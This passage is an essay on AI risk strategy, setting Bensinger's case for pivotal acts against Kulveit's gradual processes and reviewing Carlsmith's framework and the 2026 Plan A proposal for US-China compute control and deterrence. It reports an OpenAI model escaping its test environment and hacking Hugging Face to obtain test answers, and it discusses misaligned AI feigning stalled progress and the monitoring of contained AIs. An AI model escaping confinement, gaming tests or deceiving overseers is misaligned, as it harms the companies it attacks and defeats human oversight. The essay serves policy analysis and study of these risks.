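Bensinger thought Kulveit's objections were too general. He argued that people can't use a rule against expecting sudden changes to solve complex problems to recognize its exceptions, and that those who rely on it too heavily will die if AGI is one. He also thought the absence of past pivotal acts was weak evidence about AGI, because AGI is new and its effects depend on computer science and the way engineers work, not on what happened with unrelated inventions.

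He had raised a similar point in late 2021, during a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, when he questioned the role of the premise that innovations almost always have a low impact. He asked the others to suppose that some algorithm, unlike the current ones, could reason about science as well as people do without huge amounts of computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world. The history of technology is evidence about how often to expect something like that, but it can't rule it out.

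Kulveit answered that he had never said heroism makes no difference. He also thought Bensinger was conflating two claims. The first was that no smooth path leads from the present to a good future, which Kulveit found highly implausible. The second was that such paths exist but humanity won't take one without deliberate effort, which he found plausible. The second claim doesn't support a pivotal act in particular, since the effort could go into a thousand small changes.

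Bensinger also argued that humanity probably needs a sudden rescue, though he didn't claim that such rescues happen often. If the choice is between a pivotal act and extinction, it doesn't matter that most change is gradual. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the rarity of pivotal acts shows they are unnecessary, but their rarity is still relevant to whether an attempt would succeed.

Finally, he thought Kulveit's messy problem looked easier only because it was vague. In his view, anyone who describes a pivotal act in detail will immediately see what could go wrong with it, while people who speak of improving incentives may never have to say how the improvements would save anyone. Arnold took a position between the two. He had seen many plans that sounded helpful but wouldn't get humanity out of the acute risk period even if they were all combined, though he could imagine a group of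 plans that together would. Kulveit agreed that people should ask where a plan is supposed to end.

### When small measures are enough

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction each year, and some measures cut this to 5% but nothing reduces it further. Humanity's chance of lasting twenty years rises from 12% to 36%, which is a worthwhile gain. But its chance of lasting fifty years is only about 8%, so the measures would probably delay extinction rather than prevent it.

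If people keep adding measures so that each year's risk is a third lower than the last, the chance of never having the catastrophe is about 73%, even though nothing decisive happens in any one year. Kulveit was therefore right that a smooth path can end the danger. But the risk has to keep falling towards zero, and each new measure has to reduce it by more than better technology adds to it.

Kulveit complained that the definition of a pivotal act kept people from considering, for example, a process likely to make 20% of AI developers take safety seriously each year. If there are 50 careless developers and a fifth of those remaining reform each year, about 16 are left after five years and 5 after ten. This is a great success if each careless developer does a moderate amount of harm, but if any one of them can kill everyone and probably will, the last 5 are almost as bad as the original 50.

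Much depends on whether the world can survive one bad system. In a discussion with Kulveit's readers, someone who was apparently Kulveit suggested aiming for a future where no single AI is ever able to kill everyone. Another participant liked the goal but doubted it was realistic. People would need defences against microscopic machines, engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, and attempts to trick or hack governments into nuclear war, and they would need each defence before a rogue AI could use that method. With seven such defences and a 90% chance of having each in time, the chance of having them all is only 48%. The participant thought humanity would probably survive a single gap, unless the missing defence was the one against microscopic machines. With the same figures, that raises the chance of survival to about 80%. But the participant also saw many ways for two or three defences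 to be missing and leave people in serious trouble.

### Cliffs and steep slopes

Kulveit thought these disagreements came from different assumptions about whether AI progress is continuous, which he described in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). Very rapid progress can look like a sudden jump from a distance, but it still passes through intermediate stages. People who expect a sudden jump tend to divide AI into weak systems, which can't kill anyone or help with alignment, and strong systems, which can do both. On this view, people can learn little from current methods about the systems that matter, and they have to get the first strong one right.

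If there is a slope, some systems will be in between. They may be fairly general, or inclined to deceive people but bad at it. Developers could repeatedly test a model for deception during training and stop when it began to show some skill at it. They could also use a system they understood to help align a slightly stronger one. Kulveit didn't think this guaranteed safety, because he could imagine people aligning individual systems almost perfectly and still ending up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

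Gradual AI progress helps only if people can tell how far it has gone and have time to stop. One reader asked about an AI that went from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, which would technically be gradual but might as well be sudden. The reply was that its developer could still notice the AI passing the human level and halt the training if oversight was fast enough. Someone else pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving.

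Another participant understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that AI would become able to kill everyone before it became useful enough for a pivotal act. This could happen even if AI progressed gradually.

Kulveit was apparently also the commenter who had argued with Bensinger under Critch's second essay, since that commenter made the same case. He observed that Bensinger expected a sudden change in the kind of AI people build, sudden jumps in what individual systems can do, and a sudden rescue if there was to be one. He thought these views went together more often than they would if people reached each one separately. He suspected that a lifetime of mathematics and science gives people a taste for either smooth curves or sharp breaks, which then guides their search for arguments, though he wasn't saying that the arguments were wrong.

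Bensinger replied that his views went together because some of them followed from others. He argued that AGI is an invention, so at some point it goes from not working to working, and that general intelligence is useful in many fields at once. Humans never evolved a part of the brain for chemistry, and it would be hard to build an AI that excelled at physics but could not learn chemistry. If these facts make AGI a sudden and enormous danger, then whatever saves humanity will have to be fast too. He said he had no general belief in sudden change and only denied that all change is gradual.

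Kulveit's theory may well be true of many people, but it applies equally to those who like smooth curves, and it can't show which side is right. Bensinger's explanation is at least as good, since a sudden danger would require a quick response. But his explanation depends heavily on AGI being different in kind from the AI of 2022. He said that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, wasn't a "baby AGI", and that AGI would involve new kinds of thinking rather than a scaled-up version of what GPT-3 did.

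### How AI has improved since 2022

The most capable AI systems of December 2026 descend from language models like GPT-3. They work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove new theorems. Developers built them by making the models larger, training them by trial and error on difficult tasks, and giving them tools and more time to reason.

The best-known measurement comes from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It found that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete by itself grew exponentially for years. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he thought growth had probably become faster than exponential. But he said it was hard to tell because the newest models had done so well on METR's tasks.

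GPT-3 now looks much more like an early ancestor of general AI than Bensinger expected, which counts against his premise. He could fairly answer that today's agents are more than GPT-3 with extra computing power, because training by trial and error added something new. But developers added it in stages, and people could use and study the systems in between.

Those systems have also failed in ways that people survived. An OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to its test. Kokotajlo said that researchers had already seen each component of this behaviour separately. This pattern is to be expected if Kulveit is right that AI will become alarming before it becomes unstoppable. Kokotajlo still feared failures that an AI would understand its situation well enough to conceal.

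Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed close together near the frontier. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Kokotajlo's proposals, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. With so short a lead, a company would find it hard to prepare a pivotal act before others caught up. But a pivotal process would also have to restrain more developers, including some who have already downloaded a model and can't be cut off from it.

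The public record may make progress look slower than it is. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Outsiders could see a sudden jump when such a model came out, even if its developers had watched it improve for months.

None of this rules out a later jump. One reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had always expected people to find some smooth curves in AI progress in hindsight, but not for the abilities with the largest practical effects. The length of the coding tasks an AI can complete doesn't measure how close it is to overpowering its makers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, after which progress could become too fast for people to follow. Events since 2022 have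 made Kulveit's description of the approach to AGI more believable than Bensinger's, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen once AI improves itself without much human help.

### Carlsmith's three factors

Bensinger had asked for a process concrete enough to criticize, and later writers came closer to providing one. In his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, from its safety range, the most powerful AI it can build safely. The developer has to keep its frontier within its safety range.

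Carlsmith named three things that help. Safety progress extends the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely, risk evaluation shows them where that range ends, and capability restraint keeps them within it. He compared the task to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and enough self-control to stand still until the way is clear.

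Almost anyone can contribute to these factors. Researchers can share safety methods, governments can enforce limits, and investors can withdraw their money. Carlsmith wanted people to look for the most valuable improvements without demanding safety in every conceivable case. For example, a plan that had to work even if everyone could turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence might require an extremely coercive world government. But he thought it was "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and he objected to strategies that in effect accepted death in that case.

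The danger ends either when people learn to build superintelligence and get its main benefits without losing control of it, or when they stay in control by giving up some of those benefits. On the way, they might aim for a global pause, AI systems that do alignment research, or brain emulations. They might also settle into a standoff in which states sabotage each other's dangerous projects.

For a single developer, this is clearly a process of gradual improvement. With many developers, one careful company can't protect the world from a careless one, so capability restraint has to reach them all. A global pause would achieve this in one large step, and sabotage would impose it by force. Carlsmith presented these as options to work towards and didn't claim that small improvements would make them unnecessary. He also said that people who achieved a pause would still need a way forward. One reader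 suggested calling the final condition an "endgame", a state in which the risk is negligible for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. This is very close to what Critch meant by a pivotal outcome.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's forecasting group released in July 2026 and calls Plan A. It is a recommendation, written as a year-by-year story in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries follow their own interests. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of it, gave an outline in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

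1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each country can inspect. The group expects them to find about 98.5%.
3. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same rate.
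4. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AIs and people watch them.
5. Around 2040, when people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous powers, including nuclear weapons. Humans still decide ordinary policy.

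Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, when it might otherwise take only one year. According to Alexander, development shouldn't take much longer than a decade, because treaties collapse, technology gets cheaper, and either country may be training a secret AI on the missing 1.5% of chips. The group thought such an AI would need more than a decade to become decisive.

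The pause in the fourth step resembles Kulveit's nuclear plant example. Guards, monitors and restricted connections might contain an AI about as clever as the best humans, but the authors don't expect them to contain a superintelligence. They use these measures to gain time for alignment research.

No single institution carries out Plan A, so it is a process in Critch's sense. It still has at least two decisive steps. At the start, two governments agree to put nearly all the world's advanced chips under inspection. Other countries join later as observers with little voting power. At the end, the governments give AI systems enough power to stop a president from launching nuclear weapons. People could prepare for this handover gradually, but once it happened, a mistake might be impossible to undo.

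Not all of the companies would join willingly, either. Plan A requires them to publish their research so that outsiders can see what is dangerous and object to it. A METR researcher supported the idea in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, but thought it would mean "strong-arming" the world's most powerful companies into giving up enormously valuable secrets. Independent auditors might have to do a more limited version of the outsiders' job.

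Kokotajlo's group estimated a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A would happen. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thought there was roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He supported the plan because he thought the alternatives were worse.

### What happens to a country that cheats

Plan A relies on a threat called mutually assured compute destruction, which Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. China would build in Canada, and its chips would need the same permission from the United States. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres.

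The threat is necessary because the plan slows software while letting computing power grow. Forethought calculated that computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimated that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the agreement failed then, people would have far less time to react than if they had never made it.

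Forethought doubted that either country would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but Plan A requires a country that catches the other cheating to attack even though it knows it will lose its own data centres too. To prevent quick rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. A government might well decide to join the race instead. Forethought suggested that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the response more certain, but a plan based on agreement would then rely on machines that can destroy a country's industry by themselves.

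Forethought leaned towards a version that bans new chip production and lets software improve slowly. This would leave less hardware to destroy and reduce the danger of a sudden burst of progress if the agreement collapsed. However, secret projects could get leaked software much more easily than they could get data centres.

The critic who estimated the American lead at eight months thought Plan A had a problem that would arise before anyone cheated. The plan gives detailed instructions for inspecting and destroying computers but no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic thought neither country would expose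 itself this much to its main rival without better rules for settling disputes.

One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the current situation. That is probably true if both countries still fear AI. But if one stops believing in the danger, it can use the threat of destruction to get its way on other matters.

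A more formal international body wouldn't necessarily remove the use of force. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, another proposal from 2026, describes a body that controls access to its own computing power and models, while states watch both it and each other. Those states could use collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, intervene unilaterally. The aim is to prevent any one actor, including the body itself, from becoming a tyrant. But one country could still attack the computers of another that refused to accept the system.

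### If somebody finds a much cheaper method

The dispute about slopes and cliffs came up again in the discussion of Plan A. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong, feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centres would then do little good, so the reader wanted to restrict the spread of advanced AI research. One of the authors objected that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stronger restrictions if politicians would support them.

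Another participant thought such a breakthrough was unlikely, because roughly 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter similarly argued that there have been few sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading models use. Recent experience supports them. Yet Bensinger's hypothetical algorithm from 2021 was such an exception, and the AI researchers of the 2030s would include millions of machines that could work without rest.

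Plan A also describes a Plan S, under which the world shuts down advanced AI development, and says Plan S might even be better. A long halt would give people more time, but an algorithm that needed little computing power would threaten the halt too. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. If a few hundred ordinary computers were enough, they would have to search almost every office building, and a government that found the algorithm first would be tempted to keep it secret.
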